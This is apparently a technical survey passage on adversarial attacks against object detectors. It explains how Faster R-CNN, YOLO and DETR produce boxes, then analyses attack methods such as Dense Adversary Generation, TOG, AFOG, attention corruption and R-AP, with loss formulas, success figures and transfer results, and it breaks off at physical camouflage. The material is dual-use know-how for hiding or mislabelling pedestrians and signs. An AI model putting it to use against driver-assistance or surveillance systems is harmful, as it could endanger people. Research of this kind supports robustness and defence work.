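# Adversarial attacks on object detectors: from region proposals to printed patches and clothing

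## How an object detector works and what an attack must change

An object detector is a neural network trained to find every object of certain kinds in an image and mark where each one is. For a street photograph, it outputs a list in which each entry has a rectangle (the bounding box), a class label such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image classifier gives one label for the whole picture. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras run detectors, often on small devices that must keep up with live video.

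An adversarial attack causes a trained network to make errors by changing its input, not the network itself. In their survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) date the discovery of this weakness to 2014. The change can be an adversarial perturbation, which is often too small for a person to notice, or an adversarial patch, a clearly visible pattern confined to one region of the image. An attacker may want a detector to mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) call the last two a disappearance attack and a creation attack.

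These attacks all change numbers that the detector computes before it produces its list of detected objects. The detector's design determines which numbers these are and how many there are.

### Candidate boxes and duplicates

Most detectors score far more boxes than the image has objects, and several of those boxes usually land on the same object. A candidate box is any box that the detector scores before it starts discarding. To judge whether two boxes cover the same thing, detectors use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

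$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two boxes, each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Two filters then remove some of the candidate boxes. The confidence threshold discards every box whose score is too low. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box that remains and deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit. It then repeats this with the next-highest survivor until every box has been kept or deleted.

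### Three designs

A two-stage detector first finds regions that might contain an object, then classifies what is in them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard example. A stack of convolutional layers turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each position holds a few hundred numbers describing the surrounding part of the image. A small region proposal network (RPN) slides over this grid. At each position, it starts from nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, it computes four numbers that shift and resize the box to fit the object, and an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains an object of any class.

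An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels produces about 20,000 anchors. NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 cuts these to about 2,000 proposals, and at test time Ren and colleagues typically sent only the top 300 to the second stage. That stage uses the shared features inside each proposal to assign a class and refine the box again. A final round of NMS removes duplicates among the classified boxes.

Ren and colleagues also switched off parts of the RPN to see what each part contributes. With the top 100 proposals by objectness, accuracy on a standard test set was 55.1% (measured as mean average precision, explained below). With 100 proposals drawn at random, it fell to 44.6%, but with 1,000 random proposals it was 55.8%. The ranking matters because so few boxes go forward, which suggests that this part of the design is vulnerable to attack. An attack that corrupts the ranking can keep a real object from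 reaching the classifier.

One-stage detectors drop the proposal step. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, laid a grid of 7 by 7 cells over the image and had the network predict two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. The score of a box for a given class is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{class}\mid\text{object})\times\Pr(\text{object})\times\mathrm{IoU}$$

The last two factors together form the box confidence, and the IoU is the network's estimate of how well the box fits. An attacker can reduce the product by lowering either the class probability or the box confidence.

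*YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) describes the second version, YOLOv2, which matters more here because so many attacks targeted it. YOLOv2 predicts five boxes per cell and gives each box its own objectness score and class probabilities. The network shrinks the image by a factor of 32, so a 608 × 608 pixel input gives a 19 × 19 grid of cells and 1,805 candidate boxes. In the 80-class version, each box has 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one for objectness and 80 for the classes.

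Transformer detectors do not use NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first widely used one, DETR. It has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and each outputs one box with either a class or the label "no object". DETR uses 100 slots on COCO, the usual benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023), while COCO images contain seven objects on average.

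Training is what prevents duplicates. For each training image an algorithm looks for the pairing $\sigma$ of true objects $y_i$ with predictions $\hat y_{\sigma(i)}$ that has the lowest total cost, where the cost reflects both the class probability and the fit of the box:

$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\big(y_i,\hat y_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

Training matches each object to exactly one slot and pushes all the other slots towards "no object", so it penalizes a second slot that reports the same person. The model can avoid such duplicates because the transformer computes each slot's output from both the image and the other slots.

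Recent YOLO versions have borrowed the idea of one box per object. *YOLOv10* (2024) trains two output heads together, one that matches several boxes to each object, which gives a richer training signal, and one that matches a single box, so it needs no NMS in use. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that keeps both heads. The single-box head is the default and outputs at most 300 detections. The other head scores 8,400 candidates and needs NMS, but is usually slightly more accurate. Some software that runs these models on small devices cannot execute the default head, so the export tool automatically switches to the other one.

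All three designs are still in use in late 2026. Jocher and colleagues call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, which is plausible, but they work for Ultralytics, the company that publishes these versions. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues note in *RF-DETR* (2025) that most YOLO models still rely on NMS, and they claim that their own transformer was the most accurate real-time detector on COCO up to that point. Faster R-CNN is now used mainly for comparison. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of polyp detection in colonoscopy video, compared it with two YOLO versions and RT-DETR, a faster descendant of DETR. On one Nvidia H100, the YOLO models processed 164 and 182 frames a second, RT-DETR 51 and Faster R-CNN 37.5. RT-DETR was the most accurate of the four.

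### Hiding one person from three boxes

Suppose a YOLO-type detector puts three candidate boxes on one pedestrian, each 100 by 200 pixels. Box A fits exactly and scores 0.9. Box B lies 20 pixels to the right of A and scores 0.8. Box C lies 10 pixels to the left of A and scores 0.6. The confidence threshold is 0.5 and the IoU limit for NMS is 0.45.

Without an attack, all three boxes pass the threshold. NMS keeps A and deletes B and C, whose IoUs with A are 0.67 and 0.82. The output is one person.

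Suppose an attacker lowers A's score to 0.3. The threshold removes A, so A can no longer delete B. B now has the highest score, so the detector keeps it and deletes C (the IoU of B and C is 0.54). The detector still reports the pedestrian, with a score of 0.8 and a box slightly off to one side. If the attacker lowers both A and B below the threshold, the detector reports C with a score of 0.6. The pedestrian goes undetected only when all three scores are below 0.5.

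Relabelling has the same problem. If the attack changes A's label to "dog" with a score of 0.9 and NMS treats each class separately, B remains labelled as a person, and the output shows a dog and a person in nearly the same place.

In YOLOv2 the attacker faces 1,805 candidates, but most are away from the target and score close to zero, so in a single still photograph only a small group needs to change. A moving target is harder to attack because, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, an object that shifts in the frame falls into different grid cells, and a physical pattern has to work in all of them. A detector without NMS, such as DETR, has fewer boxes to suppress, but it may still be difficult to attack. DETR's slots depend on each other, so suppressing the one that detected a pedestrian could cause another to detect the same pedestrian.

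### How researchers score an attack

Two numbers recur in this literature, and they measure different things.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a set threshold, provided no higher-scoring detection has already matched that box. For each class, the evaluator sorts all detections by confidence and goes down the list, computing at each point the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. Papers that use COCO often write AP for the mean as well, and they average it over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

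A detector's score depends heavily on the IoU level. Redmon and Farhadi's YOLOv2 scores 44.0 on COCO at a level of 0.5, 19.2 at 0.75 and 21.6 on the COCO average. In the pedestrian example, the shifted box B would count as correct at 0.5 and as an error at 0.75. The software used to compute the score also affects it. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026), a study that edits the weights of YOLO26, warns that metrics with similar names can give different values in different implementations. Robinson and colleagues measured 49.3 for a medium-sized YOLOv8 whose published figure was 50.2, and they suspect that NMS had been set up differently. A one-point gap between two attacks may therefore mean very little.

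A successful attack lowers mAP, but the drop alone does not show which kind of error occurred. Missed objects reduce recall, and false boxes with high scores reduce precision. A mislabelled object reduces recall for its true class and precision for the predicted class. Thousands of false boxes with very low scores barely change mAP, because they fall at the bottom of the list of detections sorted by score.

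Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attack achieves its aim, and here the definitions vary. Wei and colleagues count only objects that the detector found before the attack:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{\text{objects still found under attack}}{\text{objects found without it}}$$

If a detector finds 80 of 100 people in clean images and 20 of those 80 under attack, the ASR is 75%. Counting everyone missed under attack would give 80%, because it would include the 20 people the detector had missed anyway. Eykholt and colleagues divide the number of video frames without a detected stop sign by the total number of frames, so any frame in which the detector would have missed a clean sign raises their figure. This probably makes little difference for a nearby sign in good light but could make a large one for a small or distant sign.

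### Computing the change

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its error. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move each weight. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image instead. The attacker also chooses the loss. For a disappearance attack, it might be the highest "person" score among all candidate boxes, and for a wrong label, it might be the gap between the scores of the true class and the desired one.

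The usual procedure is the projected gradient update. Starting from the clean image $x^{(0)}=x$, it repeats

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}))\big)\Big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the detector with its fixed weights $\theta$, $L$ is the attacker's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps its direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value and keeps all values within the valid colour range. With colours from 0 to 255, a bound of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that moves the same way each time reaches its limit after four steps and stays there.

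If the loss is the highest score among the three boxes, the procedure first lowers A's score. Once that falls below B's, the gradient comes from B's score instead, and later from C's. Eykholt and colleagues used this loss for stop signs. Using the sum of the scores as the loss would push all three down at once. In either case, the attacker normally defines the loss on the candidate scores, before the threshold and NMS, because sorting and deleting boxes gives no useful gradient.

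For a patch, the update changes only the pixels inside the patch. The attacker usually drops the bound $\varepsilon$, since a visible sticker doesn't need to resemble what it covers. The projection then only keeps the colours valid.

All this requires access to the model's weights, which makes the attack white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. The common workaround, which Wei and colleagues describe, is to query the target, train a substitute model on its outputs and compute the attack on the substitute. They also list a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the model's structure but not its parameters. Substitutes are useful because an attack computed on one model can also affect another, which is called transfer. Eykholt and colleagues tested transfer without any queries, by computing patterns on YOLOv2 and running the same kind of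 video through Faster R-CNN. Success on the model used to compute a pattern does not predict transfer, because the pattern may exploit a quirk of that network's grid or anchors that another network lacks.

The other main distinction is between digital and physical attacks. A digital attacker edits the image file, which in a car or camera would require control over the data passing from the lens to the network. A physical attacker controls only things in the scene. The pattern must still work after printing, which cannot reproduce every colour, and after the effects of distance, angle, light and the camera's limits. Changes of a few colour levels are usually lost in printing and photographing, so physical attacks rely on large, visible patterns, which the attacker optimises over many simulated views (expectation over transformation).

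Each stage of the detector offers a different target and tends to produce a different error:

| Stage | What the attack changes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | The numbers that all later stages use | Any of those below |
| Region proposals or objectness | Scores for "some object is here" | Missed objects; if raised, false ones |
| Classification | Class probabilities of the candidate boxes | Wrong labels, or misses if every class scores low |
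| Box refinement | Position and size of the boxes | Boxes that do not fit the object |
| NMS, where present | Which boxes overlap and which score highest | Floods of duplicate or false boxes, slower processing |
| One-to-one output (DETR, YOLO26 default) | The slot or box that represents an object | Missed, mislabelled or invented objects |

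## Changing the label of every candidate box: Dense Adversary Generation

To make Faster R-CNN call a dog a cat, an attacker has to change the class of every proposal on the dog with a single altered image. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) did this with their Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) method in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. DAG computes a faint perturbation over the whole image that pushes every proposal on a real object towards a wrong label.

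### The loss and one step by hand

Let $t_1,\dots,t_N$ be the proposals in image $X$. Proposal $t_n$ has the true class $l_n$, and the attacker assigns it a wrong class $l'_n$. The network's raw score for class $c$, before it converts scores into probabilities, is $f_c(X,t_n)$. DAG minimises

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{l_n}(X,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\big]$$

Each term is the true-class score minus the wrong-class score, so reducing $L$ lowers the first and raises the second. For each image, DAG randomly pairs every class with a different class, which serves as its wrong label. All dogs in one image therefore get the same wrong label, which probably helps because overlapping proposals on one dog then require similar pixel changes. The definition counts "background" as a class, so the wrong label can also be "background", in which case the detector misses the object.

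Suppose two proposals cover the same dog and the assigned wrong label is "cat". Proposal A scores 6.0 for dog and 1.0 for cat, so it contributes 5.0 to the loss. Proposal B scores 2.0 for dog and 3.5 for cat. B is already misclassified, so DAG leaves it out of this step, and the loss and its gradient come from A alone. If DAG kept B in the sum, part of the step would go toward widening B's existing error.

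The proposals that the network still classifies correctly form the active target set $\mathcal{T}_m$, where $m$ counts the iterations. From these, DAG computes a raw step and rescales it:

$$r_m=\sum_{t_n\in\mathcal{T}_m}\big[\nabla_X f_{l'_n}(X_m,t_n)-\nabla_X f_{l_n}(X_m,t_n)\big],\qquad r'_m=\frac{\gamma}{\lVert r_m\rVert_\infty}\,r_m,\quad \gamma=0.5$$

The term $\lVert r_m\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in the raw step. If that value is 0.08, a pixel with a raw step of 0.08 moves by 0.5 on the 0–255 colour scale, one with −0.02 moves by −0.125 and one with 0.004 moves by 0.025. The sign-based projected gradient update would move all three by the same amount. DAG keeps the proportions, so most of the change goes to the pixels that affect the scores most.

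After this step, A might score 5.7 for "dog" and 1.2 for "cat", a gap of 4.5. DAG then checks all the proposals again. B rejoins the active set if the change made for A has made "dog" B's highest-scoring class again. A leaves the set as soon as any class outscores "dog", even if that class is "horse" rather than the assigned "cat". The attack therefore pushes each proposal towards its assigned label but doesn't guarantee that the proposal ends up with it.

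The procedure ends when no active targets remain or after 150 iterations. Against a Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone (the stack of layers that computes the shared features), it took 41 iterations on average, and fewer than 1% of images still had active targets at the limit. DAG has no bound $\varepsilon$ on the total change, so 150 steps of 0.5 could in theory move a pixel by 75 colour levels. The actual changes were much smaller. For the VGG model trained on 2007 data, Xie and colleagues measured a root-mean-square change of 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 of one colour level.

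### Why the proposals are the hard part

The RPN computes its proposals from the image, so changing the image changes the proposals. A perturbation may make the detector mislabel every original proposal and still fail, because the second stage receives a slightly different set of boxes and classifies them correctly.

Xie and colleagues dealt with this by attacking many more boxes than the detector normally uses. While computing the perturbation, they raised the IoU limit for NMS in the RPN from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. For boxes 100 pixels wide that differ only by a horizontal shift, NMS with a limit of 0.70 deletes lower-scoring neighbours up to about 18 pixels away, while a limit of 0.90 deletes only those within about 5 pixels. The surviving boxes are so close together that a new proposal on the altered image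 probably lies within a few pixels of one that DAG already attacked, and the wrong label tends to carry over.

Of the 3,000 proposals, DAG attacks only those whose IoU with a true object and confidence in that object's class both exceed 0.1. When Xie and colleagues varied the NMS limit, denser proposals produced stronger perturbations but required more iterations.

### Results and transfer

On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with 20 object classes, DAG reduced the mAP of the VGG-based Faster R-CNN from 69.14 to 5.92. Xie and colleagues then shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation and added it to the image again. With the same colour changes in different places, the detector's mAP was 68.68, so the damage depends on how the changes are arranged and not only on their strength.

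They also tested other detectors on images with each perturbation added. The table gives mAP for Faster R-CNN with two backbones, ZFNet and VGG, trained on either the 2007 data or the 2007 and 2012 data together. R-FCN, another proposal-based detector, uses a much deeper ResNet-101 backbone here.

| Perturbation computed on | ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, 2007+2012 | VGG, 2007 | VGG, 2007+2012 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
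| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet, 2007+2012 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 74.68 |
| VGG, 2007 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 74.79 |
| VGG, 2007+2012 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 72.78 |
| ZFNet and VGG, 2007+2012, added together | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 67.25 |

The attack weakens but keeps much of its effect when the target model was trained on different data. The two training sets in the table overlap, which could exaggerate how well the attack transfers, so Xie and colleagues also trained a ZFNet model on 2012 images alone. The perturbations from the 2007 model still cut its mAP from 56.03 to 25.40. The attack loses nearly all of its effect when the backbone changes. Perturbations from the 2007 ZFNet model lower the mAP of the VGG models by only about three points. Adding the perturbations from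 both backbones to one image defeats both, but changes the image slightly more.

The third comparison was across tasks, using segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. On a separate set of 687 images, a perturbation computed on a VGG segmentation network reduced the 2007 VGG detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33, while one from the ZFNet detector reduced it only to 66.63. In this test, sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing a task. Xie and colleagues also summed perturbations from two detectors and two segmentation networks, which reduced R-FCN's score from 80.20 to 64.52, but that test used only 110 images.

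None of these targets was a one-stage detector. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether DAG's images transfer to that type. DAG reduced a Faster R-CNN's score from 67.37 to 3.56, but the same images lowered YOLOv3 only from 83.43 to 81.21. SSD300, a one-stage detector, fell only from 76.11 to 75.15 even though it has the same kind of VGG backbone as the attacked model, so a common backbone design is evidently not enough for transfer.

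The SSD300 figure needs some care, though, because that model works on 300 by 300 images and Chow and colleagues computed DAG at 600 by 600. Resizing alone removed most of the perturbation's effect. When they ran the attacked Faster R-CNN at the smaller size, its mAP was 62.89, against 65.33 on clean images. Resizing can't explain why SSD512 lost less than two points, because the attacked Faster R-CNN still fell to 46.58 at 500 by 500, a similar size.

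### Separate objectives: TOG

DAG causes wrong labels and needs an RPN to supply its targets. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced DAG's hand-made loss with the one used to train the detector. That loss compares the detector's output with a list of true objects and penalises errors in objectness, box position and class. In a TOG (targeted objectness gradient) attack, the attacker supplies a false list and changes the image until the output matches it.

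For a disappearance attack, the false list is empty. The position and class terms then drop out, since they apply only to boxes with an object assigned to them, and the loss reduces, up to a constant weight, to

$$L_{\text{vanish}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log\big(1-\hat C_i\big)$$

where $\hat C_i$ is the objectness of candidate box $i$ and $S$ is the number of candidates. Take the pedestrian with three boxes again, and treat 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 as their objectness scores. YOLOv3 obtains these by squeezing raw scores into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, and the gradient of this loss with respect to each raw score equals the objectness itself. The attack therefore pulls on all three boxes at once, with strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

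For mislabelling, the list contains the detector's own detections with their classes changed. The position term now helps the attacker by keeping the boxes where they were, so the output looks normal apart from the labels. The two papers define fabrication differently. In *TOG*, the attacker maximises the full training loss against the detector's own correct output. The later paper uses that formula for an untargeted attack. To fabricate objects, it maximises the objectness loss against an empty list, which raises the objectness of every candidate. The second definition fits the name better, since the first rewards any kind of error.

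With a bound of 8 colour levels and ten steps, the vanishing attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 83.43 to 0.31, and the fabrication attack reduced it to 1.41. Mislabelling reduced it to 4.58 when the target was the second most likely class and to 1.73 when it was the least likely. Because mAP doesn't distinguish between these errors, Chow and colleagues defined a success rate for each. An object counts as vanished only if no box of any class still covers it, and as mislabelled only if a box stays in place with the chosen label. Their fabrication measure is much looser, because an image counts as a success if the detector reports even one more object than before.

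TOG also includes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and can add to any image. Computing it for a small YOLOv3 model took eight hours, but applying it took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for a vanishing attack tailored to one image. It was weaker than the tailored attack, lowering the larger YOLOv3's score only to 14.16 and SSD512's to 46.17. Chow and colleagues call it a black-box attack because applying the pattern requires no access to the model. This is a loose use of the term, because computing the pattern required gradients from the same detector on which they measured these scores.

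### Whole-image attacks on transformer detectors

DETR and its successors lack the dense proposals that DAG attacks. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) cite a result in which DAG perturbations computed on another model reduced DETR's score on COCO from 42.1 to 28.6. DETR lost more than the one or two points that YOLOv3 and SSD lost, but the perturbation was also larger, with a budget of 16 colour levels.

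An attacker with access to the transformer's weights doesn't need DAG. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) applied the ordinary projected gradient update to DETR's class scores. Ten steps within a bound of 10 colour levels reduced its AP from 42.0 to 9.5. The dependence between DETR's slots evidently gives little protection against an attacker who can change every pixel.

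Nazeri and colleagues measured transfer as the AP lost by the new model divided by the AP lost by the model used to compute the attack. Attacks computed on DETR transferred to three close variants at 106 to 109%, doing slightly more damage than they did to DETR itself, and to Faster R-CNN at 55%. They call the transfer to Faster R-CNN limited and suggest combining different detectors as a defence. But 55% of a 32.5-point loss is still about 18 points. On KITTI, a set of driving photographs, the corresponding rate was 78%, high enough that a second detector of a different design would add little protection.

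AFOG, by Yahn and colleagues, uses a loss that covers both the classes and the boxes. It also multiplies the perturbation by a second map, learned during the attack, which strengthens the change in some pixels and weakens it in others. They call this an attention map, but it is separate from the attention inside the transformer. In ten steps, with the perturbation bounded at 8 colour levels, AFOG reduced DETR's score from 42.1 to 4.1. The learned map improved the result by 15% on average over twelve detectors. When the attack failed, it was most often because the detector still found the central subject of the picture, such as a person.

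Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, left the detector's output out of the loss altogether. In DETR's encoder, each position in the feature map computes a score for every other position, turns these scores into weights and uses them to average information from the whole image. The attack considers only positions inside boxes that the detector found on the clean image, and it moves their scores towards a fixed wrong pattern $Z^\star$:

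$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{h,\,p,\,q}\big(Z_{h,p,q}(x+\delta)-Z^\star_{h,p,q}\big)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $Z_{h,p,q}$ is the score that a chosen position $p$ computes for position $q$ in attention head $h$ (the heads are parallel copies of the mechanism). The mean runs over all heads, all chosen positions and every position $q$ in the feature map. In the simplest pattern, called dispersion, all scores are zero. Each chosen position then receives the same average of the entire image, which doesn't help distinguish a dog from the lawn around it. Dispersion reduced DETR to 0.97, while random noise within the same bound left it at 39.9.

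Jayasundara and colleagues claim the strongest results so far on both DETR and DINO, a later relative in which each position reads only a few sampled points. They take their rivals' figures from the AFOG paper but leave out its vanishing version, AFOG-V, which trains the perturbation against an empty list of objects, much as TOG does. With it included, the ranking changes (mAP on COCO, 8 colour levels, ten steps):

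| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Attention attack, dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

The attention attack is clearly stronger on the original DETR, but AFOG-V does better on DINO with every backbone in the table. A different wrong pattern, which reverses the order of the attention scores, brings the Swin-L model down to 1.44, but it was selected after comparing four patterns on that model. The experiments support the claim that corrupting attention is enough to disable these detectors, but they don't establish that it works better than attacking the output.

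Perturbations transfer strongly between the two designs. Those computed on DETR reduced DINO from 49.2 to 12.19, and those computed on DINO reduced DETR from 42.1 to 12.35. Both models used a ResNet-50 backbone, so the tests can't separate the effect of the shared transformer design from that of the backbone.

### The attacker must control the pixels

All these attacks assume that the attacker can write exact colour values into the image the detector receives. Someone who uploads a file to an online service can do that, provided the service doesn't resize or recompress it too heavily. An attacker who had broken into a car or a security camera would also have to alter the video frames as fast as they arrive. AFOG takes 1.45 seconds per image against DETR on an Nvidia A100, and 54 seconds against the billion-parameter EVA model. A universal pattern avoids this delay because it is computed in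 advance, but the attacker would still have to break into the system to apply it.

The attacker also could not print the perturbation and hold it up to the camera. DAG's changes average less than one colour level, and shrinking the image to half its width undid most of them.

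## Suppressing region proposals: the Robust Adversarial Perturbation attack

*Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) attacks the region proposal network (RPN), the stage that decides which boxes reach the classifier. Its method, R-AP, alters the image so that the RPN gives real objects low scores and badly placed boxes, whereas Dense Adversary Generation changes the objects' class labels. Most detectors of the time used an RPN, as did instance segmentation networks, which outline each object pixel by pixel. Li and colleagues therefore claimed that R-AP would degrade all of them, including models whose details the attacker doesn't know.

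### Lower scores and misplaced boxes

R-AP acts only on positive proposals, which are those whose IoU with any true object exceeds 0.1 and whose objectness score exceeds 0.4. The IoU threshold is loose, so a box that barely overlaps a dog can still count. The score threshold excludes the many boxes that the RPN already scores as background.

Let $s_j$ be the score of proposal $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the proposal is positive and 0 otherwise. The label loss is

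$$L_{\text{label}}=\sum_{j} z_j\log s_j$$

Minimising this loss lowers the proposals' scores. The scores come from a sigmoid, so the gradient of $\log s_j$ with respect to the raw score is $1-s_j$. A proposal with a score of 0.9 therefore has a gradient of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.5. This seems the wrong way round for an attacker, since the most confident proposals are the most likely to survive the ranking. TOG's vanishing loss, by contrast, has the largest gradient for the highest scores.

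The shape loss targets the RPN's four box offsets:

$$L_{\text{shape}}=\sum_{j} z_j\big[(\Delta x_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta y_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta w_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\big],\qquad \tau=10^5$$

In Faster R-CNN, a horizontal offset of 0.5 moves the box by half the anchor's width, so the network could never output the target of 100,000. The target only sets the size of the gradient. The derivative of each squared term is about −200,000 whether the current offset is 0.1 or 0.5, so the attack pushes every positive box right and down and makes it larger. If a box 100 pixels wide fits a dog exactly and then moves 50 pixels sideways, its IoU with its old position is 0.33, and the classifier receives half the dog and a strip of background.

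R-AP adds the two losses without weights. The label loss has a gradient of at most 0.6 in magnitude with respect to each raw score, while the shape loss has a gradient of about 200,000 with respect to each offset. With the published settings, the shape loss should almost entirely determine the direction of each step, unless changing the pixels affects the offsets far less than the scores. Li and colleagues tested neither loss alone, so it is unclear how much the label loss contributes.

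At each step, R-AP computes the gradient $g_t$ of the summed losses with respect to the image $I_t$ and rescales it to a fixed length:

$$I_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(I_t-\frac{30}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}\,g_t\Big)$$

The attack stops when no positive proposals remain, when it has taken 210 steps, or when the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, falls below 30 dB. This ratio is $10\log_{10}(255^2/\mathrm{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared change in brightness. At 30 dB, the root-mean-square change is about 8 levels out of 255. Li and colleagues chose the 30 dB limit because lossy image compression typically gives values between 30 and 50 dB.

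Every run reached 210 steps with the image still above the 30 dB floor. On a 640 by 480 image, 210 steps of this length couldn't push the image below the floor even if they all pointed in the same direction. No run stopped early for lack of positive proposals either, so R-AP evidently damaged detection without removing every proposal on the objects.

### Does a shared component make the attack universal?

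Li and colleagues computed one perturbation on the RPN of each of five Faster R-CNN models with different backbones. They tested each perturbation on all five models and on R-FCN, whose RPN they had not used. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on 3,000 random COCO images.

| Perturbation computed on | VGG16 | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
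| None | 59.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 58.7 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| VGG16 | 5.1 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| MobileNet | 56.8 | 11.0 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.8 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 52.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 | 17.3 | 54.4 |
| All five, added at half strength | 37.5 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 47.0 |

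The attack is highly effective against the model that supplied the RPN. The VGG16 detector's score falls from 59.2 to 5.1, while Gaussian noise lowers it by only half a point. A single perturbation is much less effective against other backbones. The VGG16 perturbation lowers the ResNet-50 model's score by 11.6 points, compared with 49 points for the perturbation computed on ResNet-50. The MobileNet perturbation lowers every other detector's score by less than three points.

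Perturbations didn't transfer better between similar backbones either. The VGG16 perturbation did slightly more damage to each of the three ResNet detectors than the perturbations from the other two ResNets did.

These results weaken the argument based on a shared component. The detectors share the RPN design, but each RPN has its own weights and processes features from its own backbone.

Adding the five perturbations together improves transfer but weakens the attack. The mixture lowers R-FCN by 13.1 points, to 47.0, whereas the best single perturbation lowers it by 8.1. But the VGG16 model now drops only from 59.2 to 37.5, even though the mixture includes its own perturbation. Results are similar on two segmentation networks, with Mask R-CNN falling from 60.3 to 43.6 and FCIS from 61.0 to 45.9.

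It isn't clear that attacking proposals transfers better than attacking labels. Dense Adversary Generation lowered an R-FCN model's score by 10.8 points with only two perturbations added together, though it was tested on an older dataset and with differently trained detectors.

At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.7, the five-part mixture reduces R-FCN's score from 50.0 to 35.9, a relative drop of 28%, compared with 22% at 0.5. The larger drop at 0.7 gives some indirect evidence on the shape loss, because badly fitting boxes would produce it. However, a general weakening of the detector would also produce it, since a tight fit is harder to achieve.

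### Universal Physical Camouflage

R-AP needs control over the image file. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, adapted the attack on proposals to patterns that people wear or that cover a car's bodywork. Their loss for the RPN of Faster R-CNN is

$$L_{\text{rpn}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\Big[\mathcal{L}(s_i,y)+s_i\,\lVert d_i-\Delta d\rVert_1\Big]$$

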